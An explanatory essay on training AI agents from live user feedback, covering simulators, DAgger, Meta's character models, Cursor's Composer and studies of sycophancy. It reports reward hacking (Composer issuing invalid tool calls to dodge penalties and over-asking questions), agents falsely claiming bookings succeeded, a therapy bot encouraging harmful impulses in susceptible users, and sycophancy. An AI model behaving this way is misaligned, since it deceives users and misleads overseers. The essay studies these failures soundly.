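A language model that plays the customer can talk to every new version of the agent any number of times. These conversations provide new replies, new situations and complete outcomes without risking sales. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless designed IterPO to train without a user simulator, because simulators are difficult to build and validate, and many specialised tasks don't have one. Simulation is easier for agents that write code, since a real computer can run their commands, but the person giving the instructions is still hard to simulate.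 This is why Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, prefers to train on real users.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares simulated users with real people in customer service tasks. Agents succeeded with real people 63.6% of the time. Most general-purpose simulators gave higher success rates, up to 77.8%. The simulators were too polite and wordy, offered the relevant information at the start, and went along with the agent's mistakes. Only 1.0% of the messages from a simulator based on GPT-4o were short, compared with 15.3% of human messages. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) also found consistent differences between people and simulated users.

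More simulated conversations won't correct this kind of error. The most lenient simulator was wrong by 14.2 percentage points. A success rate estimated from 12 real conversations has a standard error of about 14 points, so even unlimited conversations with that simulator would estimate the success rate only about as accurately as a dozen real ones.

A simulator that overestimates every reply's success by the same amount can still rank replies correctly. It can rank them wrongly if the error varies from reply to reply. Suppose real customers reveal their budget only when the agent asks, and asking raises the sales rate from 30% to 40%. Simulated customers, however, mention their budget straight away and buy half the time whether or not the agent asks. Asking takes an extra turn, so with a discount factor of 0.95 it lowers the simulated return from 0.50 to 0.475. Training on this simulator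 would therefore teach the agent not to ask, and the real sales rate would fall from 40% to 30%.

A simulator is still useful for finding obvious failures before release, or for practising situations that rarely come up in the logs. A firm can easily check it by replaying an old A/B test. If version 1 sold more than version 0 to real customers, it should also do so in simulation. A simulator that passes this test may still score the next version wrongly, because training will favour replies that exploit the simulator's remaining errors.

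### Expert labels on the agent's own mistakes

An expert can also provide new information by showing what the agent should have written. The usual method is to record the expert at work and train the agent to imitate the recordings, but these don't show how to recover from mistakes the expert never makes. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake on each action until its first mistake, after which all its actions are bad. In a task with 50 actions, it will take about 11 bad actions on average. If it could recover immediately after each mistake, the average would be 0.5.

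Dataset Aggregation (DAgger) addresses this by having the expert label situations that the agent reaches. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied it to agents that fix software bugs. A 30-billion-parameter coding model served as the expert, or teacher, and the students had 4 and 8 billion parameters. At each turn, a random draw decided whether the teacher's action or the student's would run. Either way, the student learned to imitate the action the teacher chose for that turn. The teacher acted less often as training went on, so more of the situations came from the student's own behaviour.

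The table shows how many of 466 real bugs in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark each agent fixed. In on-policy distillation, the student acts alone and learns from the teacher's token probabilities in the situations the student reaches.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Imitating the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
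| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, with turns mixed | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so part of DAgger's lead could be luck, although DAgger came first at both sizes. A separate measurement supports the explanation. On situations that the 4B student reached, the KL divergence between the student and the teacher fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 under ordinary imitation, then rose to 0.126 with more training. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10.

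The benefit of practice in the student's own situations may depend on how capable the student is. *Towards Understanding the Benefits of Online Imitation Learning* finds that when the student can represent the expert's policy, imitating recordings alone is enough to match the expert on a number puzzle and reasoning tasks. A small student may be unable to fully copy a much larger teacher, which would make such practice more valuable. The bug-fixing tasks also take many more turns, so early mistakes can affect more of the later turns.

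For a sales assistant, experienced staff could write better replies for the conversations in version 1's logs. These replies don't depend on whether a particular customer happened to buy, and staff can write them before the conversations end. But rewriting every reply in 400 conversations, with five replies each, means writing 2,000 messages. The firm would still need version 1 to talk to customers, or to a simulator, to find out which situations it reaches.

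Expert replies can improve the policy directly, but they don't give the critic any new returns, because no customer has answered them. They also reflect the experts' beliefs about what sells. If the experts wrongly think customers like repeated offers of a home visit, the agent will learn to make those offers.

Suppose 80% of customers would have bought after reply C, instead of 20%. Version 0's logs would be the same, because it never sent C. Reweighting, KL penalties, pessimism and ensembles use only those logs, so each would produce the same agent in both cases. A good simulator or an experienced salesperson might predict which case is real, because each uses information outside the logs. To check the prediction, the firm would have to send C to some customers.

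## How do companies run the loop on real users?

Meta and Cursor have published detailed accounts of running the loop on live products. Meta releases a new version of its chat model every three to six weeks and tests each one on users for seven days. Cursor updates its coding model as often as every five hours, which leaves no time for a seven-day test. Meta trains against a reward model that scores one reply at a time, Cursor turns users' reactions directly into rewards, and neither company describes a critic like IterPO's.

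### From conversations to a new version at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* covers 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight between August 2024 and spring 2025. Meta's aim was engagement, which it measured by breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of days on which the average user takes part. Depth is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who take part.

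Depth can be misleading on its own. Suppose half the users send 20 messages a week and the other half send 2, for an average of 11. If a new version drives away all the light users, the average rises to 20 even though nobody sends more messages. Breadth falls, so a firm needs both measures.

Live use produces millions of conversations, far more than Meta can train on. Meta filters them for privacy and safety and removes near-duplicates. It then adjusts the sample so that at least 10% are first turns, which shape a user's first impression, and no character supplies more than 3%. Annotators compare two replies to the same conversation and pick the more engaging one, or rewrite poor replies. Meta filters the pairs by differences in length and emoji count so that the reward model doesn't learn to judge replies by these features.

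Meta uses the comparisons to train two kinds of reward model, both with 70 billion parameters. One scores single replies and supplies the reward in training. The other compares two replies and picks the better one, which gives Meta a second check when it evaluates a new version. Meta also trains smaller models on user behavior, for example to predict whether someone will write back within ten minutes. It found these predictions too easy to exploit when used directly as rewards, so it uses them only to help select replies for the chat model to imitate.

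Annotators often disagree about what is engaging, which makes progress hard to see. In one experiment, Meta had three annotators judge each pair. Training raised a reward model's agreement with one randomly chosen annotator from 59.0% to only 60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, it rose from 66.8% to 71.0%. One label per pair was enough for training, but a company that also tested its reward model on single labels might conclude that training had barely improved it.

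Training starts from Meta's existing Llama 3.1 70B, so improvements carry over between versions mainly through the data. Several candidate models write replies to recent user messages, and the reward model keeps the best reply to each message if its score is high enough. The new version first learns to imitate these replies, along with other examples. A short round of DPO then fixes urgent problems with safety and style. Finally, the model writes new replies to fixed conversation histories and learns from the reward model's scores, much as IterPO's policy learns from its critic's. Meta now uses GRPO for this step, after it raised breadth by 1.52% over online DPO in an A/B test.

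Meta also has to choose which conversations the model practises on. It tried those with the lowest average scores, assuming they were the hardest. But longer conversations got lower scores regardless of difficulty, so role-play and romantic chats appeared four times as often as they should have. Meta now prefers conversations in which the scores of different drafts vary widely. This should also help because GRPO trains on noise when all the drafts score about the same.

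Before a release, Meta runs standard benchmarks and measures how often its reward models score the new version's replies above the old one's. It also checks for changes in behavior such as reply length, emoji use and needless refusals. The new version must pass automated safety checks and a review by red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful replies. In the A/B test, 10% of traffic typically gets the new version and another 10% keeps the current one.

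### What the seven-day tests found

The table shows the change in engagement for each version released after the launch, with 95% margins of error. The last two columns show how often the reward model rated the new version's reply higher than the old one's, on user conversations and on conversations from Meta's internal testing.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users | Win rate, internal |
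|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

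In Meta's detailed figures, breadth and depth both rose in six of the eight versions, although Meta reports gains in both for seven. Each measure rose in seven versions, but breadth fell in V8 and depth fell in V12. Both gains were larger than the margin of error in four versions (V10, V11, V13 and V14).

In most of the simulated experiments, the gains faded after two or three rounds, but Meta's continued, and V13 and V14 were among its most successful versions. However, some releases also added features. Meta introduced image generation in V9 and credits it with all of that version's improvement, a 1.7% gain in breadth. In V10, the characters began to offer images unprompted, which Meta considers the main reason for that version's gain. The tests also lasted only a week, so novelty may have affected the results, and the tests can't show how much of each gain lasted.

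### Why V12 failed

On user conversations, the reward model scored V12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, the highest rate of any release. Yet depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. Meta attributes this over-optimisation in a live product to training that had pushed the model towards replies the reward model couldn't score reliably. The same comparison on internal conversations had given a warning sign, with a win rate of only 43.7% for V12.

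User signals may have contributed to V12's failure. Meta cites that failure as one reason it stopped using its predictions of user behaviour as direct rewards, which suggests that V12 was trained on such rewards.

Meta now tries to keep the win rate below 65%, and ideally near 60%, though it gives the limit as 70% in its discussion of user signals. The table gives little support for an exact ceiling. V11 and V14 both brought large gains with win rates of 66.5% and 68.1%, and V14 came after Meta had adopted the limit. Across all eight releases, the correlation between the win rate on user conversations and the change in depth is only about 0.1.

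The gap between the two win rates separates V12 from the others more clearly. It was 27 points for V12 and 11 points for V14, the next largest. A large gap is therefore a sensible reason to delay a release, but one failure is too few to show how reliable this sign is.

Meta's pre-launch results show why a high win rate on a reward model is weak evidence of improvement. Annotators compared each of six successive versions with the one before it, and preferred the new version 51.3% of the time on average. The reward model preferred it 56.3% of the time. Part of this difference may come from annotators choosing almost at random between similar replies, which pulls their average towards 50%. But the model was also trained to score well on the reward model, so its win rate there would probably have risen faster than human approval anyway.

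### Fresh conversations as training material

Meta ran one A/B test that directly compared fresh data with older data. It trained two models from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights), one on conversations from the latest version's traffic and the other on conversations from earlier versions. The model trained on fresh conversations did better by 10.6% in depth and 1.6% in breadth. Meta gives no margins of error for this test, but the margins for depth in its release tests were all below five points, so luck is unlikely to explain the gain in depth.

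The test isolates the effect of fresh prompts (the conversation histories that the model replies to in training), because in both cases the model being trained wrote its own new replies. The result therefore shows that training on conversation histories from the latest version helps, which agrees with the earlier experiment in which training on a model's own conversations improved its fifth-turn replies. It doesn't show whether a newly trained reward model would give better scores. Measuring that would require another A/B test, with the same prompts and two reward models of different ages. Such a test might well show a further gain, since Meta's reward models lost accuracy quickly on later data.

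Besides coming from a different version, the fresh prompts came from more recent users, who may have brought new topics and used new features. Meta doesn't say how old the other prompts were.

Fresh conversations can also pass on a model's bad habits. Meta tried to reduce emoji use by hiding emojis from the reward model, so that they could not raise a reply's score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Meta concluded that the model was copying the style of earlier turns in its training prompts. Meta now cleans the prompts as well as checking the reward model.

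### Cursor's five-hour cycle

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor was training its coding model, Composer, in March 2026. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current checkpoint, converts the users' reactions into rewards, and updates all the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through automatic tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and deploys it if they show no significant decline. Each cycle takes about five hours. The process depends on quick feedback, which usually arrives within an hour after Composer suggests an edit.

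Jackson and colleagues describe taking rewards from users rather than from a fitted critic. The reward reflects what a user did after seeing a suggestion, so nobody has to predict reactions to replies that no user has seen. The disadvantage is that this method doesn't let Composer learn from unsent drafts, which IterPO's policy does, so every example Composer learns from has been shown to a user.

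This method also needs data from the current policy. Jackson and colleagues don't name their algorithm, but the basic formula for learning directly from rewards shows why:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\,r(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the policy's average reward in situation $s$, and the left side is the change in the weights that raises it fastest. Each reply contributes according to its reward $r(s,a)$, and the average is over replies from the current policy $\pi$. If the replies came from an older policy, the developer would have to reweight them. With a new checkpoint every five hours, the model being trained is the same, or nearly the same, as the one that produced the replies.

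Jackson and colleagues add that the rewards are noisy even with on-policy data, so each update needs a large batch. They also expect older data to make over-optimisation more likely. Fresh data don't prevent every such problem. Composer still learned to exploit flaws in how Cursor calculated its rewards.

In A/B tests with an earlier model, Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't give the number of users, the length of the tests or any margins of error.

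Gains this small can be measured only with many users. If 80% of edits normally stay in the code (an invented figure), a relative rise of 2.28% brings the share to 81.8%. Detecting that difference would take about 7,500 independent edits from each version. A popular code editor can collect that many quickly, but a renovation firm with 400 conversations a month can't.

Cursor hasn't published a comparison between the five-hour cycle and a slower one. *AIGQ* (2026) reports such a test for a model that suggests search queries on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. In a ten-day A/B test on live users, updating the model every day with rewards based on clicks consistently raised the click-through rate. But a click follows a suggestion almost at once and depends little on what the model does later, so daily updates may help less when a sale takes a week to complete.

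Longer coding tasks will slow Cursor's feedback as well. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours before a user looks at the result. Users will then judge finished work, which gives a clearer signal but fewer examples. Composer also still trains in simulated environments, and Cursor attributes the improvements in Composer 2.5 partly to making its training environments more complex.

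Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that Cursor became Grok Build in November 2026, so the five-hour cycle may no longer be in use.

### Assistants that train on one person's work

Researchers have also built loops for personal assistants, which have far fewer conversations than Composer. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains an assistant while it is in use. A second language model, the judge, reads each reply together with what happened next, such as the user's answer or the output of a command. It rates the reply as good, bad or neutral several times, and the majority vote becomes the reward.

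Some answers also contain a correction, for example that the assistant should have checked a file first. The judge turns this correction into a short hint. The assistant's model then recomputes the probabilities for its old reply with the hint added to its context, and training moves the probabilities it gives without the hint towards these. In the experiments, the system updates the weights after every 16 samples. Serving and training run separately, so users don't have to wait for updates.

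The judge's task is easier than that of IterPO's critic because the judge has access to the user's actual reaction. But an immediate reaction can be misleading. If a user thanks the assistant for a report and finds a serious error in it the next day, the assistant has already received a reward for the flawed report.

The main test used a 32-billion-parameter language model to simulate three users: a student who wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The assistant, a 4-billion-parameter model, counted as having learned a user's preference once its first reply satisfied that preference in three sessions in a row. This took an average of 10.3 sessions when all three users shared one assistant model and 15.0 when each had their own. An assistant that kept notes in an external memory called Mem0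 took 14.5 and 15.1 sessions, respectively. Training was therefore clearly faster than keeping notes only when users shared a model.

These preferences were much simpler than a real person's. The teaching assistant, for instance, counted grading as detailed if it had at least 100 tokens. With real users, it would also be hard to tell whether an update had helped, because a success rate of 50% measured on 16 replies has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points.

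In *Sleep-Time Training*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) update the assistant overnight instead. A stronger language model corrects the assistant's attempts at the day's tasks. The system runs the corrected steps, and the assistant learns to imitate the ones that work. It then attempts the tasks again. The stronger model replaces the first bad action in each attempt, and the assistant continues from there. GRPO trains the assistant on both the original and the repaired attempts, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

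Liu and colleagues tested this method on four days of invented office tasks for one simulated user. Their score multiplies three parts: how much of the task the assistant completed, how few steps it wasted, and how well it followed the user's preferences. An assistant that scored 75% on each part would get 42. After three nights, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 40.8 with this method and 21.8 with their version of OpenClaw-RL. A 9-billion-parameter model scored 41.0 with this method and 31.6 with OpenClaw-RL. The smaller model's score on tasks kept out of training rose after every night.

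Much of Sleep-Time Training's advantage over OpenClaw-RL probably comes from the stronger model, GPT-5.6-Luna, which wrote corrections for Sleep-Time Training but only judged replies for OpenClaw-RL. The method also has to retry a task from the same point, which is possible with simulated services but not with a customer who has already left. And it uses a lot of computing for one person's assistant. The 4-billion-parameter model needed 12.3 GPU-hours per night, or about an hour and a half on eight GPUs.

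### Testing a release and undoing it

The faster a company releases new versions, the less thoroughly it can test each one. Meta ran one A/B test for seven days, and in that time Cursor could release more than 30 checkpoints. Cursor can run automatic tests on all of them, but a week-long A/B test has to compare a single checkpoint, or the whole updating process, with an older version. Automatic tests are good at detecting code that no longer works, but they are less likely to show that users have become slightly less satisfied.

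*SAGE* (2026) describes a quicker way to test on real users, in which the developers change the agent's prompt but not its weights. They look for failures in live conversations and write one to three new prompts that pass a clinical review. An A/B test then compares these with the current prompt for about 48 hours, long enough to see whether users come back the next day. The developers reject any prompt that does worse in offline tests of safety or sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). They then replace the current prompt with the remaining one that shows the largest gain, or keep it if none shows a gain.

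This rule will often pick a prompt that was just lucky. If all three new prompts are exactly as good as the current one, one of them will still score highest 75% of the time. Switching to an equally good prompt does no harm, but the gain measured in the test won't last.

| System | When feedback arrives | Data for each update | Test before release | If a version is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's characters | After annotation | A sample from millions of conversations | Offline checks and a 7-day A/B test | No procedure given |
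| Composer | Within an hour | Billions of tokens | Automatic tests | Not deployed if the tests show a decline |
| *SAGE* | The next day | Conversations with the current prompt | Clinical review, safety tests and a 48-hour A/B test | The current prompt stays |
| OpenClaw-RL | With the next message | 16 samples | New weights go straight into use | No procedure given |
| Sleep-Time Training | Overnight | Attempts at 20 tasks | None between days | The next day's training continues from it |

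A firm can easily go back to an old prompt, or to old weights if it has kept them, but it first has to notice the problem. Meta's release dates for V12 and V13 are 41 days apart, and Meta doesn't say whether it withdrew V12 in the meantime. If Meta compared V13 with V12, part of V13's 19.4% gain in depth only made up for V12's loss, and the gain over V11 was about 16%.

The failed version's conversations are still useful after a rollback because they show how people responded to replies that the reward model overrated. That version's preference labels are easy to reuse, but pooling its returns is as risky as pooling those of any other old version.

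In this comparison, only Meta, Cursor and *SAGE* report results from real users. OpenClaw-RL and Sleep-Time Training have shown improvements only in simulation. Meta publishes margins of error for its releases, but not the number of users in each test or the number of annotations used for each version. A firm can't work out how much data it would need for a similar gain from Meta's or Cursor's figures.

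Neither company describes keeping a group of users on an old version for several months, which would show how much of the improvement lasts and how much the updates have achieved in total. Meta reports that total engagement grew strongly over the period, but acknowledges that the model updates were not the only cause.

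## What can go wrong even when the data are fresh?

New data make a critic better at predicting the outcome the developer measures, but they can't show whether that outcome is the right one to pursue. If it isn't, each round makes the agent better at producing the wrong result, and every new batch seems to confirm that training is working.

Suppose the renovation firm counts a sale whenever a customer agrees to buy in the chat. An honest answer about the schedule persuades 30% of customers, and 5% of those later cancel. A promise to finish before Christmas persuades 40%, but half of those cancel when they learn the real date. Out of 100 customers, the honest answer brings in about 28 jobs and the promise brings in 20. A critic trained on fresh chats will score the promise at 0.40 and the honest answer at 0.30, and both scores correctly predict what the firm measures. The policy improvement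 theorem still holds, so switching from the honest answer to the promise raises the measured return, even though the firm gets fewer jobs.

### How Composer learned to avoid bad scores

Cursor trains Composer directly on users' reactions every few hours, so stale predictions are hardly a concern. But Jackson and colleagues describe two ways Composer learned to exploit its reward.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward.

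In a made-up example, a satisfied user gives a reward of 1 and a dissatisfied user gives −1. If Composer completes a hard task 20% of the time, a valid attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call is discarded and contributes nothing. Training makes valid attempts less likely, so everything else becomes more likely, including broken calls. On an easy task with a 90% success rate, valid attempts average 0.8 and training reinforces them. The broken calls therefore appear mainly on hard tasks. Collecting more data would not have helped, because Cursor removed the broken calls from every batch. Cursor solved the problem by keeping them as negative examples.

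In the second case, part of the reward depended on the code Composer changed, and there was no penalty for code it didn't write. If an edit that stays earns 1 and one that the user removes earns −1, an edit with a 40% chance of staying averages −0.2. Asking a clarifying question earns 0, so Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never penalized asking, however many questions Composer had already asked. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing less, and changed the reward to stop the decline.

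The same behaviour could raise the share of edits that stay in the code, one of the figures Cursor uses to judge its updates. Suppose that out of 100 edits, 80 are easy and 90% of them stay, while 20 are risky and 40% of them stay. The overall share is 80%. If the agent replaces all the risky edits with questions, the share rises to 90%, but only 72 edits stay instead of 80. Cursor's reported gain on this measure may well be real, but confirming it would require a count of completed work.

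Another problem is that in a long task, one bad tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward, so the reward provides little information about that mistake. Cursor therefore trained Composer 2.5 with hints, much as OpenClaw-RL does, but only at the turn where the mistake happened. A hint might be a list of the available tools.

### What users can and can't notice

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation. A model that cheats in a simulated task gets a higher score, but real users want their work done, so they object, and their objections alert developers to the problem. This argument holds up well for failures that users notice quickly. It is much weaker for harm that appears after the reward has been calculated, and Composer's reward is usually calculated within an hour.

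Some problems with AI-written code take months to appear. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checks rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases persisted. Further analysis suggested that these problems slowed later work.

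The projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, and the editor let developers choose models from several companies. The study therefore doesn't show that training on user reactions caused the problems. Its findings also depend on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have developed similarly. But the study still shows that a user can accept an edit that causes problems only much later.

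Users can also misjudge the immediate benefit. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks. The developers estimated that Cursor made them 20% more productive, but it increased the time they took by 19%. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is probably out of date, but the developers' misjudgment is still a reason not to treat user satisfaction as proof of success.

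*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) seemed to show that ordinary RLHF exploits this kind of misjudgement. People had three minutes to check answers about a long story or ten minutes to check a program. After RLHF, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved more of their wrong answers.

However, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* found serious flaws in the setup. The training code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model wasn't given the story. With these flaws fixed and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in the one setting tested. The re-examination didn't repeat the human study. It leaves little support for the claim that standard RLHF with paid annotators misleads people, but it accepts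 that training on user feedback has done so in live products.

### An accurate reward model for the wrong outcome

Meta's experiment with heart reactions is an example from a live product. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would respond to a message with a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, but 10% of the million training examples had one.

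The reward model was good at its job. For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions in live tests. Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, with different weights on predicted hearts alongside the usual rewards for helpfulness and safety:

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Replies with "bye" | Helpfulness score |
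|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | n/a | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

Each version answered at least a million prompts. The 95% margins run from about 1% to 19% for the moderate version and from 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. They are probably somewhat too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts from the same user as independent.

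The aggressive version started ending conversations for no reason and responded to unclear messages with repeated goodbyes. The moderate version didn't repeat goodbyes, but it answered one greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Meta's V12 failed because its reward model gave high scores to replies that users didn't like. Here the prediction was right, and hearts increased. The mistake was treating hearts as a measure of conversation quality. Users often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. A goodbye is therefore a sign that a satisfied user is leaving, but saying goodbye earlier doesn't make users more satisfied.

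The trade looks worse in absolute numbers. Per million messages, the aggressive version got about 280 more hearts than the baseline and used "bye" in about 21,000 more replies. Most of the extra hearts may have come from its more cheerful tone rather than the goodbyes, but a firm would still have to decide whether the extra hearts were worth a 16% drop in the helpfulness score.

Meta had chosen hearts partly because they correlated with retention. Users whose rate of leaving hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But those users were talking to a chatbot that Meta hadn't trained to collect hearts. People may both leave hearts and come back because they like the product, and if so, persuading them to leave more hearts won't bring them back more often. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness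 score is high, which should still allow a goodbye at the natural end of a conversation.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and hasn't shown how much the ratings alone contributed.

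The release had passed the kinds of tests that other companies rely on. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and decided to trust the users' response.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

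More A/B data probably would not have prevented this. The tests used ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they partly measured the same approval that training had rewarded. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a larger test only measures that approval more precisely. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and said OpenAI would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help when people come to regret a flattering answer, but not when they never learn that the advice was bad.

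### Learning which users to mislead

An agent can also learn to treat some users much worse than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models in rounds on feedback from simulated users. In one task, the agent tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the agent badly when it mentioned the error. Within a few rounds, the agent learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

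In another task, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful impulses, such as a temptation to use drugs. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement to act on the impulse. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the conversation and encourage their impulses, while still giving everyone else good advice.

Suppose ordinary users approve of good advice 80% of the time and of encouragement 10% of the time, while the susceptible 2% approve of good advice 30% of the time and of encouragement 90% of the time. Good advice for everyone gets an average approval of 79%, and encouragement for everyone gets 11.6%. A targeted policy that gives each group what it approves of more often gets 80.2%. Training therefore favours the targeted policy even though the susceptible group is small, and a large enough A/B test would show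 a small improvement.

The obvious precautions worked poorly. Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety training data, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved scores on safety benchmarks. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The agent then stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage people from booking, which was harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change from the original model, and they showed none when 2% of users were susceptible.

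The main weakness of this evidence is that language models played the users. Williams and colleagues also described the susceptible users as gullible in the text the chatbot saw, although the result held without that description. Later work supports the same conclusion. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), training on feedback from a population with 10% biased users raised a model's measured deception rate from 26.9% to 30.5%.

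In real conversations too, users sometimes approve of exchanges that could harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, or replace the user's own values or decisions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average.

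Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written and regretted it at once. Others acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and most of them still believed the theories when the conversation ended, so even waiting for users to express regret would miss many cases. This study shows that ratings would reward the behaviour, but not that training on ratings caused it. A developer might not realise that such a reward exists. Corrêa and colleagues warn in their planning study that users' choices about which outputs to keep can act as a hidden reward that conflicts with safety training.

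### When the agent changes its users

So far the users have stayed the same while the agent changed. In practice, an agent also affects who keeps using it and what they want. Researchers call this a performative effect, because the model helps to produce the data it is supposed to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it with a function $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution of data after a model with parameters $\theta$ has been deployed. In a simplified loop, where the developer trains and deploys a single model, each round solves

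$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right],$$

where $z$ is one logged example and $\ell$ is the training loss. The new model fits the users as the previous release left them, but it will serve users whom it changes in turn.

The simplest such change is that people leave. Suppose half of an assistant's 1,000 users want short answers and half want to chat. A chatty version keeps 90% of the second group in each round but only 60% of the first. Users who want to chat then make up 60% of those remaining after one round, 69% after two and 77% after three. A critic trained on the third batch will correctly estimate that most current users want to chat. But no user's preference has changed, and more than half of the original users have left. The company could detect this by tracking everyone who tried the assistant, including those who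 left.

Users' preferences can also change. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute chat. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support above a person's. Yet talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it in future, whether or not they had chosen it at first. In a 28-day study of 981 people, run with OpenAI, daily conversations shifted preferences from people towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

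An increase in use can reflect habit or attachment as well as quality. In a month-long randomised study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that distress at separation from the AI grew by about 1.9 percentage points a week. It grew faster when the AI sought a relationship with the user, even though the quality of the relationship declined over time. A reward based on return visits would probably count this attachment as success. *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-day Google DeepMind study of 992 people, attributes several changes in how people interacted with AI mainly to repeated exposure rather than personalisation.

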